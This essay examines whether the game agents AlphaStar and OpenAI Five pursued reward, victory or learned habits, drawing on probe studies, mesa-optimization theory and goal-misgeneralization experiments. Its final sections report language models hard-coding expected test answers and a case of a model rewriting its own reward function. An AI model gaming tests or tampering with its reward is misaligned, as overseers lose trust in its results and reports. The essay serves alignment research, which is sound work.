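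Pietikäinen blamed StarCraft players' habit of "spam clicking", for example giving the same order several times when once would do. According to Boing Boing, which quotes his analysis, he argued that AlphaStar picked up the habit from the replays and couldn't unlearn it, so DeepMind had to raise the limit on its clicking speed. Presumably the useless clicks would otherwise have used up the agent's allowance. With the higher limit, the agent then developed strategies that depended on superhuman bursts of useful actions.

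If AlphaStar did spam click, this would be unusually clear evidence of imitation. A click that changes nothing in the game can't make a win more likely, so neither pursuit of winning nor reinforcement of successful actions explains it well. Human replays contain plenty of such clicks, and a penalty for departing from human play would help to preserve them. The clicks also barely hurt the agent's play while the limit on actions was loose. The habit would therefore show that imitated behavior persisted when it had little effect on reward, but not that it persisted when it lowered reward.

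The rest of Pietikäinen's argument is less convincing. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that spam clicks differ from fast, useful actions. An agent that never lost the habit of useless clicking would gain no advantage from it. Pietikäinen's objection works if DeepMind raised the limit because of the spam, the agent then turned its spare clicks into useful ones, and DeepMind kept the higher limit. The commenter doubted that Pietikäinen was arguing this. Pietikäinen's account of DeepMind's motives was also a guess, and DeepMind could have tried simpler remedies, such as removing useless clicks from the replays or adding a small penalty for every click.

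The broader complaint about speed has more support. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, considers it "mostly correct" that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could, though he adds that comparing it with people is harder than it looks. DeepMind had concluded in January that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not its click rate, reaction time or lack of a camera. DeepMind's figures for average speed don't justify that conclusion. The camera agent's high internal rating doesn't either, because DeepMind had trained that agent against the league, and it lost the one game it played against MaNa.

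The final version of AlphaStar had tighter limits. It could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, so repeated identical clicks presumably didn't count. In its games on Blizzard's matchmaking service, AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions was slightly higher than people's, but its peaks were much lower. As Protoss, for example, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute and peaked at 587, while human players averaged 165 and peaked at 1,814.

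DeepMind also tested other limits in its small-scale training setup:

| Limit on actions, compared with the standard one | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| Standard | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, so spam clicks can't have been using up much of the allowance that the agent needed. (DeepMind also found that the standard limit didn't affect the strength of the supervised policy.)

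More surprisingly, removing the limit made the agent 148 points worse. An agent without a limit can do everything a limited agent can, so the best possible policy can't have become weaker. Training must have found a worse policy. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents' training may have gone more into refining their control of units than into learning varied strategies. If so, training had strengthened whatever brought quick improvement against the current opponents, and the agent kept doing it at the expense of better ways to win. That would be evidence for learned habit, although these were short runs and DeepMind didn't test the explanation.

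It would also fit MaNa's victory over the massed Stalkers. An agent with very precise control can win many training games with an army that a human player would consider unsuitable, so it may get little practice at choosing a better one.

Even the final AlphaStar could select units more freely than a person can and target places outside the camera view more accurately. Vinyals and colleagues say that "because of the human prior" it doesn't seem to exploit these abilities. They cite a statement by TLO, who had become a consultant to the project and is a co-author of the paper. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise but not superhuman, and noticed that it sometimes missed things when he attacked in several places.

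TLO's observations support the claim that AlphaStar rarely used these abilities, but don't show why. The human prior is a plausible reason, but the agent may also have failed to discover how to use the abilities, or they may be less useful than they sound. DeepMind reports no experiment in which it removed the human prior and the agent began to use these abilities.

### Anonymous games on the ladder

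In its 2019 games on the matchmaking service, often called the ladder, AlphaStar played all three races on four maps. Opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but didn't know when they were playing AlphaStar. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised after 50 games. For the final round, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts, partly to avoid identification.

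These conditions suited DeepMind's aim of measuring AlphaStar's strength against the usual range of opponents. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A person who knew which account to look for could have studied its games, planned a counter-strategy and tried it repeatedly.

If people had beaten AlphaStar repeatedly with the same trick, that would have exposed gaps in what it had learned, but wouldn't necessarily have shown that it wasn't trying to win. The network was frozen and its memory covered only the current game, so it couldn't learn from a previous defeat. Even an agent that pursued only winning could have lost 20 times to the same trick. Failure to adapt within a single game is better evidence of habit, because the agent has at least had a chance to see what its opponent is doing.

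AlphaStar showed signs of rigidity. It used a narrow range of units in Zerg against Zerg and lost to uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Critics on discussion forums also argued that the ladder agents repeated mistakes from the earlier matches and that people could reliably exploit them. A commentator quoted by Garisto (2019) called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far, but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

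A small repertoire of units is weak evidence of what an agent has learned to pursue. Human players also specialize, and an agent trying to win might sensibly stick to the units it controls best. It would be more revealing if AlphaStar kept to them even when it was losing and knew how to play a better alternative, but the unit counts don't show whether it did.

Imitation can't fully explain the ladder results, because the final agents were far stronger than the supervised policies. But this improvement is equally consistent with an agent that pursued victory and with one that had learned thousands of effective habits.

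### From group fights to gathering resources

OpenAI Five did not train on human games, so imitation does not explain its style. Berner and colleagues warn that the style is hard to analyse rigorously, and they describe it mostly through human players' comments.

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large group fights to accumulating resources for later. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage. If the other team avoided fighting, OpenAI Five fell behind and could not recover, and these losses could take more than 45 minutes.

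The match records from August 2018 show the same pattern. OpenAI Five's three wins that month averaged 21 minutes, and its five losses averaged 44 minutes. This exaggerates the difference somewhat, because its opponents surrendered in all three wins. By October, OpenAI Five could also win long games, and it beat the professional team Lithium twice in games lasting over 48 minutes.

The early preference for fighting fits the intermediate rewards well. A successful fight brings gold and experience within seconds, and OpenAI Five began training with a discount horizon of one minute. But fighting may also have been a good way to beat its own copies, which fought just as readily. An opponent that refused to fight would have been rare in self-play, so the agent had little chance to learn how badly its approach could fail. It may have been pursuing nearby reward, repeating a habit formed against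 familiar opponents, or trying to win with poor information.

As it improved, OpenAI Five began to concentrate resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still relied on large battles when it was ahead, but avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind.

Its play became more human even though it had no human play to imitate. This makes MaNa's remark about AlphaStar's "very human style" harder to interpret, because some features of good human play may simply be good ways to play. Useless clicks are better evidence of imitation, since they give a player no advantage in StarCraft.

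OpenAI Five's later style fits a concern with winning better than its early fighting does, but an agent pursuing the shaped reward would have changed in much the same direction. Collecting gold still earned reward in itself, so an agent that was losing fights could earn more by doing that instead. By then OpenAI had also raised team spirit and lengthened the horizon, so a hero lost less reward by leaving gold to a teammate and gained more by investing for later.

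The final agent still played differently from people in some ways. It moved heroes around the map more often and was better at judging when a hero with little health could risk an attack. It also used consumable items and powerful abilities more readily, whereas people tend to save them for a better opportunity.

Discounting and OpenAI's time factor could both have encouraged this, since they favoured early gains over late ones. But people may save these things for too long, in which case using them sooner also improves the chance of winning. The attacks by wounded heroes are similarly ambiguous. They show that the agent did not always protect its health, which earned it reward, but it might have taken the same risks if it was weighing health against the reward for a kill.

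OpenAI Five's reflexes may have helped too. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for a typical person reacting to something they see. It also received all its information at once, while people have to click on different parts of the map to get it.

### OpenAI Five against the public

To test whether people could exploit these habits, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days in April 2019, in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. Players knew they were facing the agent and could try again as often as they liked, so the event came closer to testing for exploitable habits than AlphaStar's ladder games had.

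OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 of them, to 29 teams. Its win rate of 99.4 per cent includes 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned, some before play started because they didn't like the selection of heroes. Leaving those games out lowers the win rate only to 99.0 per cent.

Since 29 teams shared 42 victories, 13 of the victories went to teams that had already beaten OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five lost one game in about 173. At that rate, those 29 teams would have needed around 2,250 more games to win 13 more times, nearly a third of all the games in the event. More likely, some of them were unusually strong or had found a strategy that worked more than once. Berner and colleagues don't describe how these teams won, so we can't tell whether they exploited a particular habit of OpenAI Five's.

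The average team played just over two games, so most had little time to look for weaknesses. Rerun later beat the final OpenAI Five almost every time, which shows that the agent had some.

The Arena results are good evidence that OpenAI Five's skill wasn't limited to beating copies of itself. Thousands of unfamiliar teams must have put it in many situations it had rarely met in training, and it nearly always won. This is evidence against the idea that it relied on a narrow set of fixed routines. The results don't show whether it was pursuing wins or pursuing gold, kills and towers, because a team that collects more of these than its opponents usually wins. Well-generalized habits would also have produced the same results.

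### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

OpenAI also looked for plans inside the network, because a planned attack on a tower and an opportunistic one may look the same to someone watching the game.

Berner and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict something about the game from the contents of the agent's memory. One probe predicted whether the team would win. Others predicted which enemy buildings a particular hero would soon help destroy. If a probe makes accurate predictions on new games, the memory contains information related to what it predicts.

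The training data came in segments of about 30 seconds, most of which ended long before the game did. OpenAI therefore set the win probe's targets using the same method as for a value function. In the last segment of a game, the target was 1 for a victory and 0 for a defeat. In earlier segments, it was the probe's own prediction at the end of the segment, so if the probe predicted a 70 per cent chance of winning at that point, the target for the whole segment was 0.7. Over many games, the final results came to influence the predictions for earlier stages.

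For buildings, the target also depended on time. With the two-minute horizon that OpenAI used, an event t seconds away has a target of about

e^(−t/120)

The target is 0.78 if the hero will help to destroy the tower in 30 seconds, and 0.47 if it will do so in 90 seconds. A prediction of 0.47 could therefore mean that an attack is likely but some way off, or that one is close but uncertain. It doesn't mean a 47 per cent chance.

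Berner and colleagues describe what these probes predicted during two attacks in the first game against the world champions, OG. In one, two of OpenAI Five's heroes began attacking a tower at the bottom of the map, and the predicted probability that they would help destroy it rose. The probability fell to zero when human players chased the heroes away. About half a minute later, soldiers on OpenAI Five's side, which the game controls, destroyed the tower anyway.

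In the other, all five heroes attacked a tower in the middle. Just before it fell, some of OG's heroes came to defend it, and most of OpenAI Five's heroes chased them a fair distance away. The predictions for those heroes dropped accordingly.

Both episodes can be described as plans that the agent made and then changed. In the second, the heroes clearly weren't fixed on landing the final blow. But the whole team received the reward for a tower no matter who destroyed it, and chasing the defenders could also lead to kills. The heroes could have left to pursue victory, to pursue intermediate rewards, or out of a habit of chasing enemy heroes whenever they come close.

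In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) studied these predictions more systematically. They trained probes on the memories of successive versions of the agent and tested them on 1,000 self-play games. Probes using memories from later versions could predict attacks on buildings further in advance. Raiman and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent was planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

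They also give examples from both games against OG. In the first, the probes predicted an attack on towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later OpenAI Five was about to complete it. By then the predictions included towers inside OG's base, which OpenAI Five attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the probes predicted an attack on a tower on the left side of OG's base, but stopped predicting it when an OG hero came to defend.

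Each update in OpenAI Five's training traced the effects of earlier calculations back through only 16 steps, or about two seconds of game time, so it is impressive that the agent's memory contained information about events a minute ahead. This is evidence against the simplest kind of habit, in which the agent reacts to what is in front of it without keeping any useful information about what comes next.

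However, information about the future needn't be a plan. Suppose an agent's only rule is to walk to the nearest enemy tower and attack it. Its memory contains the heroes' positions and directions. From these, a probe can learn to predict that five heroes heading towards a tower will probably attack it within a minute, even though the agent never represents the attack as a goal.

Some of Raiman and colleagues' own results illustrate the problem. They also trained probes to predict when the enemy would destroy one of OpenAI Five's buildings. These predictions kept improving until the end of training, after 56,000 versions of the network, while predictions of the team's own attacks stopped improving after about 10,000. The agent certainly wasn't planning to lose its buildings, so the same method can find accurate predictions where there is no plan. (The enemy in these tests was another copy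 of the agent, which may have made its behaviour easier to predict.)

Other probes predicted kills and deaths. In one example, the predicted chance that a hero would die rose sharply while enemies chased it, then fell as it escaped. The hero's memory evidently contained information about the danger, but this doesn't show that the information caused it to run away.

Raiman and colleagues found another kind of knowledge in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the network uses to represent actions and items. At the start of training, the vectors for actions with similar functions were no more alike than any other pair, but they became much more alike as training went on. This suggests the agent had learned which actions do similar things, knowledge that would be useful whatever it was pursuing.

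OpenAI let the win probe's training slightly adjust the agent's main network, including the memory, whereas the building probes learned without affecting the agent. Training the win probe therefore gave the network a small push to store information about winning, so finding that information there is weaker evidence that the agent needed it to choose its actions.

Predictions of winning are known to have affected one decision, the selection of heroes. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after the human team chose its first hero. But people had written the program that compared these numbers and picked the heroes. The predictions also reflected the agent's own abilities. They rated the hero Earthshaker lower than human players did, because OpenAI Five had trouble aiming one of that hero's spells.

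To find out whether the agent used such information during play, researchers would have to change it. For example, they could alter the part of the memory that predicts an attack on the middle tower, leave the game unchanged, and see whether the heroes go somewhere else. Neither Berner and colleagues nor Raiman and colleagues report an experiment like this. They also don't report how well a probe could predict attacks from the agent's current observations alone, which would indicate how much the memory adds.

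If changing the memory redirected the heroes, that would be strong evidence that the agent used an internal representation of the tower to choose its actions. It still wouldn't show why the tower mattered, since destroying towers both earned reward directly and helped the team win. To find out, researchers would need to modify the game so that destroying a tower made victory less likely, and test an agent that had enough information to predict that effect.

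## Do these agents support the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five show that training on reward can produce very strong play, at least with the help of human games, designed opponents or shaped rewards. They are much weaker evidence that such training produces agents that pursue reward, because nobody appears to have tested whether these two were pursuing reward, pursuing something else or acting out of habit. Generalizing from them therefore requires relying on theories of what reinforcement learning does to a network, and on experiments with smaller agents that are easier to test.

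### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) makes perhaps the boldest claim for reward. It hypothesizes that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skills, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A rich environment demands all these abilities, so nobody needs to reward them separately.

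Silver and colleagues think that almost any reward might be enough to produce general intelligence. For example, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help it and eventually build a corporation.

Silver and colleagues support this claim with AlphaZero (the successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games), agents that play Atari games and robots that learn to grip objects. AlphaStar looks like obvious evidence too, and Silver helped to write the paper about it, but they cite it only once, in a passage on imitation, as a success for behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce a teacher's actions. They don't cite OpenAI Five at all. They don't explain their choice of examples, but AlphaZero is a cleaner one because it had no human games to copy and no reward until the game ended.

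DeepMind's ablation without human data does not refute the hypothesis, which is about agents that succeed in maximizing reward. The agent in the ablation was rewarded only for winning, and it failed, ending up below the weakest scripted bot. Silver and colleagues also allow for knowledge that an agent has before it starts learning. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it can learn about lions, and designers can supply such knowledge to artificial agents. AlphaStar's supervised policy could count as knowledge of this kind. Similarly, OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers fit a footnote that allows an agent's internal reward to differ from the designers' goal if the designers chose that reward to serve the goal.

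A hypothesis that can accommodate so much is hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that Silver and colleagues repeat that reward is enough without offering specific evidence. The charge of vagueness seems fair, but the criticism about evidence seems too harsh, given AlphaZero.

Silver and colleagues also make a more testable conjecture, that powerful reinforcement learning agents in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated abilities. The ablation counts somewhat against this, because StarCraft II is a complex environment and the agent learned almost nothing from two days of reward. This evidence is limited because Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs.

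AlphaStar is harder to reconcile with their view that intelligence will emerge in some form whatever the details of the environment. They treat other agents as part of the environment, and DeepMind's choice of opponents greatly affected AlphaStar's strength, even when the reward and human data stayed the same.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to expressing everything an agent should achieve as one number. Maximizing a weighted sum of several objectives can miss good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 on the first objective and 0 on the second, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the weighted sums for the first two policies are 10w and 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. The third policy's sum is always 4, so no choice of weights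 makes it the best, even though it is the only one of the three that suits someone who needs at least 3 on each objective.

This objection has little force against AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a tightly constrained task such as Go may have one clear objective, and the same is true of StarCraft II and Dota 2. OpenAI added up rewards for gold, kills and towers, but wanted these only as a means of winning. The objection matters more for anyone who wants to extend these agents' success to tasks outside games, where people often want several conflicting things.

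Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't imply that a trained agent pursues reward. Silver and colleagues call the hypothesis "agnostic to the nature of the agent". For example, a squirrel's behaviour may serve to reduce its hunger even if nothing in its brain represents total hunger over a lifetime.

### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argues that reward strengthens the computations in the network that led to it, and that trained agents therefore won't pursue reward.

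Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce reward maximizers because it selects agents for high reward. He replies that evolution selected animals for spreading their genes but didn't produce animals that care about spreading their genes. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

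StarCraft II links reward, victory and the destruction of enemy buildings especially closely. Except in games that ended in surrender or a draw, AlphaStar received its +1 when it destroyed the last enemy building. An agent that pursued reward would play much like one that pursued victory or one that aimed only to destroy buildings. No choice of opponents could show which goal an agent had, because the link comes from the game's rules.

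Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy. Turner argues that these proofs don't apply to realistic agents, because the proofs assume that the agent explores everything. A person who never tries a drug won't learn to seek it, however rewarding it would have been. OpenAI's early agents had the same exploration problem with Roshan, the creature they learned to avoid before they were strong enough to kill it.

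Turner also disputes the common view that a reward function expresses what its designers want, and he cites reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample. In OpenAI Five, for example, the reward of −0.6 for killing an enemy hero offset other rewards for the same kill, so the number makes sense as a training setting but not as a measure of how good a kill is.

Turner's original argument partly depended on timing. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent has them, and he expected agents to know nothing about reward early in training, when their goals take shape. In a later post, he gives up this argument for language models, because they learn the concept of reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

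The argument still fits the two game agents. OpenAI Five started with random parameters, and AlphaStar had learned only to predict commands in StarCraft games, so neither had learned from text. However, OpenAI Five's policy shared most of its network with the value function, so from the beginning training also pushed the network to predict future reward. The policy might have come to rely on that prediction. But predicting how much reward will follow from a fight is different from knowing that a training program assigns reward, and there is no evidence that the policy chose actions to raise the prediction.

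Some of Turner's critics consider the class of agents he discusses narrow and largely obsolete, and object that it leaves out programs such as AlphaZero, which search through possible moves. Turner suspects that whether an agent pursues reward depends on how much of its computation while acting consists of search. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five did no built-in search during play, so they would be poor examples for the critics to use, since they belong to the class that both sides largely agree is the least likely to pursue reward.

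OpenAI Five did have one component that explicitly maximized something close to reward, the search that picked its heroes before a match. But people wrote that search rather than training it with reinforcement learning.

### Could training have produced a search for another goal?

An agent could also pursue a goal of its own that differs from reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) studies this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. The training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches for good parameters. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

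Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. By this definition, wins alone couldn't show that AlphaStar was an optimizer, because that depends on how the network reaches its decisions.

They do give reasons why training might favour a network that searches. Suppose an environment has N different situations, each needing its own policy, and training can apply a total amount P of optimization. Teaching the network to search with power x uses up f(x) of this total. Training can spend the rest on preparing good habits, but has to divide it among the N situations. The search is available in full every time, so the amount of optimization in each situation is

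(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x², so that each increase in search power costs more than the last. The best x is then N/2, as long as training can afford it:

| Number of situations | Best search power | Contribution of prepared habits to each situation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 |

Teaching a network a separate answer for each situation works best when there are few situations, but when there are many, it is better to train a network that can work out the answer.

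StarCraft II and Dota 2 present an enormous number of situations. Both agents also had memory, which Hubinger and colleagues think makes learned search easier because a network can store intermediate results. Neither agent had a built-in search like AlphaZero's, so a learned one would have been more useful. AlphaStar's human data might also have contributed to learned search, since Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people, who plan, may require a network to do something like planning.

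Other considerations favour habits. The formula assumes that every situation needs a completely different policy, but most fights in StarCraft have a lot in common, so a habit from one can help in the next. Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to favour habits when a network must act quickly, and when developers spend far more computing power on training it than on running it. Both conditions applied to these agents, with OpenAI Five choosing an action every 0.133 seconds. The theory therefore makes no firm prediction about either agent, and its proponents expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

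If a network does learn to search, its objective may be a proxy that usually goes along with reward but is easier to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with human evolution. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children 20 years later. Feeling pain gets the child to protect its toes with much less computation.

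OpenAI used its shaped reward to do by hand what this theory expects training to do by itself. An agent rewarded for gold doesn't have to work out how gold helps it win. But OpenAI put gold into the reward, so an agent that pursued gold would be pursuing part of what training rewarded.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, the match between what designers want and the reward they specify, from inner alignment, the match between that reward and the objective inside the network. OpenAI Five is a good example of an outer mismatch, because training missed a change to 128 parameters that won more games but left the shaped reward about the same. Nobody has shown an inner mismatch in either agent, which would first require showing that the network had an objective.

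The theory also suggests that agents will become good at pursuing proxies before they learn to pursue the real objective, since doing so requires the same skills plus an understanding of how the proxies contribute to it. OpenAI Five's shift from fighting constantly to patiently accumulating resources looks a little like this. But OpenAI lengthened the time horizon over the same period, which could have caused the shift whether or not the agent had any objective.

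### Smaller agents that pursued the wrong thing

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play simpler games using PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI Five used. They then tested the agents, without further training, in versions of the games where the reward no longer came with something that had accompanied it in training.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
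|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level | The coin could be anywhere within reach | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese was always in the top right corner | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
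| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys, with reward only for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest |

In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In the changed levels, it still avoided monsters and jumped over obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases like this, where the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

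These experiments are a clear counterexample to the claim that training on a reward always produces an agent that pursues that reward, but they don't show that the agents had internal goals. Langosco and colleagues say they have not demonstrated mesa-optimization, and a fixed habit of moving right would explain the CoinRun result.

AlphaStar's known failures, by contrast, look closer to capability failures. When it lost to a cannon rush, or when an earlier version kept building Stalkers against MaNa's Immortals, it played badly for the situation rather than skilfully achieving some other aim.

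Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish the two kinds of failure. It compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some reward with the path's probability under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a policy heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a reward. The probability was only 7 per cent for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The test would be very hard to apply to StarCraft or Dota, because the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments and the method doesn't naturally fit games with several agents.

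Keys and Chests is the closest parallel to the two game agents. Keys were useful in training because they opened chests, just as workers in StarCraft are useful because they gather the resources for an army. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys partly because they gave more frequent feedback than chests. An AlphaStar that built workers for their own sake would be making the same mistake, since it received no reward for its economy. The equivalent case is less clear for OpenAI Five because gold did earn reward. Pursuing gold at the expense of victory would be a failure by OpenAI's standards, but the reward could still have encouraged it.

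### Would more varied training have helped?

Misgeneralization was easy to reduce in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which scattering the coins across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

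The kind of variety in training mattered. CoinRun generates a new level every time, but this didn't teach the agent to seek the coin as long as the coin was always at the end. AlphaStar's league and OpenAI's randomized heroes, items and starting conditions also produced a huge variety of games, but most of that variety tested the agents' skills and did little to separate victory from the things that come with it, such as a bigger army or more gold. Opponents who won from behind would have weakened that connection.

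Measuring what an agent pursues is difficult even in CoinRun. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent did 3.63 per cent better than a baseline. It may have learned to seek the coin, but the study notes that it may only have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. The study's scores also differed considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Telling an agent's goal from its skills is much harder in StarCraft or Dota, where nearly every skill helps it win.

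Langosco and colleagues also found that an agent's policy and value function can learn different things. In CoinRun, the value function was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. When the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent kept moving right in all 114 tests, even though the predicted value fell.

AlphaStar's and OpenAI Five's forecasts may not reveal their aims. OpenAI found accurate predictions of winning in OpenAI Five's memory, but the CoinRun result shows that a policy can ignore the predictions of the value function used to train it. The CoinRun agent's movements were simpler than anything in Dota, so a mismatch between predictions and behavior could be much harder to notice in OpenAI Five.

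### Planning in Sokoban

Researchers can test whether an agent plans by looking for a plan in its network and then changing that plan. Taufeeque and colleagues, and separately Bush and colleagues (2025), report planning inside agents trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. Planning is useful in this puzzle because the player has to push boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one permanently stuck.

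Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network which way the agent would later move and push the boxes. They then altered the representations of these future moves, and the agent's behaviour changed to match. OpenAI's work on the memory of OpenAI Five did not include this kind of intervention.

The result shows that model-free training can produce planning without a built-in search algorithm. This removes one reason to assume that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had only habits, but it doesn't show that they planned. A Sokoban player can see the whole puzzle, and nothing moves unless the player moves it. In StarCraft and Dota, much of the map is hidden and opponents constantly interfere, so a detailed plan soon goes out of date.

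Finding a plan in a network also does not show what the plan is for. A network that works out how to get a box onto a square may represent only boxes and squares, and nothing that corresponds to reward. Likewise, a plan in OpenAI Five to destroy a tower might include nothing that corresponds to reward.

### The parallel with language models

Developers often train language models in a sequence like AlphaStar's. A model first learns to predict human text, as AlphaStar learned to predict human commands. Reinforcement learning then changes its output, often with a KL penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. Silver and colleagues hint at the same comparison, since they cite AlphaStar as a success for imitation and, in the same passage, cite a system that learned to summarize text with human feedback.

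Silver and Sutton think imitation has limits. An agent that learns only from recorded data is mostly limited to problems already solved in that data. For example, data about squirrels collecting nuts won't contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can find its own mistakes and discover new behaviour. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they apply this view to current AI and argue that agents should come to learn mainly from their own experience and less from human data.

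AlphaStar supports part of this argument, since playing games made it far stronger than agents that learned only from recorded games. But in DeepMind's ablation, learning from play worked best when human data continued to guide it.

Language models have also led Turner to consider reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have learned from their training text that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may then act that way. Developers could also tell a model to prioritize reward, or train it to do so. Since a model already has the concept of reward, training can strengthen thoughts about it.

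None of these reasons applies to AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. Language models could therefore come to seek reward in a way that the game agents could not, so evidence that neither agent pursued reward would be little reassurance about language models.

Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a language model into a reward optimizer. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. However, Turner acknowledges that a model could also choose ordinary actions for the sake of reward, which the experiment didn't measure.

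Language models in 2025 often cheated at tasks, for example by writing the answers a test expected into their code instead of writing code that worked. Turner calls this specification gaming, meaning that a model earns reward by completing a task in an unintended way, and he distinguishes it from wanting the reward itself. He makes the same distinction in a forum discussion of models that cheat, where he argues that the AI is optimizing for something like passing the tests.

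Critics reply that models cheat precisely because they optimize reward. A commenter on the forum version of Turner's post, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, also doubts that his distinction between tampering with a number and gaming a task is natural, since tampering can count as gaming if the task was to change that number.

A model may mention reward in its written reasoning without being a reward maximizer. As Turner points out, "to get higher reward, I should do X" could express a real desire for reward, but it could also be a loose way of talking about doing well, a phrase copied from texts about AI, or a step towards some other goal. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five produced no written reasoning, so researchers have even less evidence about whether these agents sought reward.

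OpenAI Five may have done something like specification gaming when all its heroes gathered in one lane to fight for quick rewards and neglected the rest of the map. AlphaStar had less opportunity to do this because its reward for winning came directly from the result of the game. By contrast, a language model's reward often comes from incomplete tests or from another model's judgement, which can be wrong.

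AlphaStar's changing opponents further weaken the comparison with language models. An AlphaStar agent that relied on a trick soon met others that had learned to defeat it, so the behaviour that earned reward kept changing. A reward model usually stays fixed while a language model trains against it, so a trick that earns undeserved reward can keep working. For language models, a KL penalty also protects against errors in the reward, because it limits how far the model can exploit them. The result of a game has no such errors, and AlphaStar's penalty helped mainly by preserving useful human strategies.

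OpenAI Five was also many times smaller than a large language model, with about 159 million parameters, and it played only one game, with 17 heroes. Its training gave it no incentive to learn about anything outside that game, including the people who trained it.
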